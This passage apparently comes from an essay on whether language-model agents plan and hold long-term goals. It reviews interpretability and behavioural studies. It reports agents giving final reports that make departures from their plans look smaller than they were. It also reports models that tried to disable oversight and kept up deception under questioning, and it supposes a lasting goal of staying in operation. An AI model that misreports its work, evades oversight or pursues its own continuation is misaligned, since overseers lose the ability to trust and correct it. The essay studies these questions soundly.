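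Later work also suggests that a model's activations can predict future tokens without much planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that, in Gemma 2, features that developed through pre-caching were less useful for predicting future tokens than those that directly helped predict the next token. How far ahead a model prepares can also depend on its training task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while those trained to find a path prepared further ahead.

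Even pre-caching doesn't require a represented goal, any more than a cicada nymph's underground preparations for daylight do.

### Agents that write down their plans

Current AI agents are mostly language models that can use tools and work through many steps. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They commonly write out a plan first and reason in ordinary text as they work, so researchers can read their plans without a probe but still have to find out whether the agents use those plans.

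*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes 396 trials, each combining the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The borrowed reasoning substantially influenced which action the model preferred, but had less influence when the model already strongly preferred one. The written reasoning therefore helps to cause the action, at least until the model has nearly settled on one.

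However, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps they had written down. People were no more likely to intervene after these departures, so many of the changes may have been sensible. An agent can also change its steps without changing its goal. The agents' final reports are a less reliable guide to what happened, because they tended to describe departures from the plan as closer to it than they were.

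In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that writes code. They gave it 253 sets of instructions, each listing two to four jobs, such as checking whether a list contains any palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose output indicates which job comes next. Three tokens before the model started a job, they could turn this output into a description that matched the job at least 90% of the time. When they transplanted the output into an unfinished program in another language, the model usually wrote code for the same job in that language. The activations therefore represent what the code should do, not just the next few words.

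The model also has to keep working towards the goal while it writes. It can't pass an internal state forward indefinitely, because each transfer to a later token uses up one of a limited number of layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps re-reading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and works on what is left. Consistent with this, they could make the model switch to a different job partway through by changing what the 122 heads read from the instructions. A bird with a continuous map would also compare its goal with its present position, but it would have to hold the goal in memory.

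### Where an agent's horizon comes from

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare 40 suppliers and deliver a report tomorrow. The agent may act with tomorrow in view for several reasons:

- *The user's instruction* describes an outcome a day away, and the agent can re-read it at any time.
- *The training objective* may have rewarded whole tasks, which would strengthen early steps such as saving notes, whether or not the agent represents what the notes are for.
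- *A lasting goal*, such as staying in operation, would be stored in the model's weights and would still be there in the next task.

A devaluation test is easy to run on an agent because the user can tell it that the outcome no longer matters. If the user cancels the report, an agent that is only following the instruction should stop. An agent with a trained habit of saving notes might save them again in the next job, even if nobody will need them. An agent with a lasting goal would keep pursuing it whatever the user asked for.

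In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on an agent based on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The agent therefore usually took the key only when it needed it, but sometimes behaved more as if it were following the rule "see key, take key". This tendency probably comes from training, though the prompt's explanation of what keys do may have contributed.

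Evidence for a lasting long-term goal is harder to get, partly because some of the best-known tests give the model the goal. *SchemeArena* (2026), which tests whether agents will scheme, puts the long-term goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier tests by the research organisation Apollo Research, in which models including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also received a long-horizon objective. Some then tried to disable oversight, and often kept up the deception when questioned. These results matter for safety because they show that models will pursue a long-term goal by means nobody asked for, but they don't show that the models would have had such a goal without the prompt. Persistence under questioning doesn't show this either, because the models could still re-read the objective and their earlier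 answers.

Better evidence would be a model that pursues the same aim across many unrelated tasks, without any instruction mentioning it and even when this makes its work worse. Researchers could then look for an internal state that produces the aim and test whether changing that state removes the aim from all the tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that their method can also reveal something about the intentions of a misaligned model, so it might help researchers find such a state.

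Leela's preference for safe play meets part of this standard because it is stored in the weights, nobody asked for it, and it makes the network pass over winning moves. But it is a lasting tendency in how the network chooses moves, with no sign that it represents anything beyond the game.

### What a cuckoo cannot be told

An AI agent can benefit from its user's foresight as well as its developers'. A user who expects a supplier to go bankrupt in March can ask the agent in December for a plan to replace it. But no one can warn a young cuckoo that the coming winter will be unlike any its ancestors survived.

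The agent also depends more on the information available to it at the time than a young cuckoo does, because the cuckoo inherits its programme. If someone deletes the agent's instruction and notes, it may have nothing left that refers to March.
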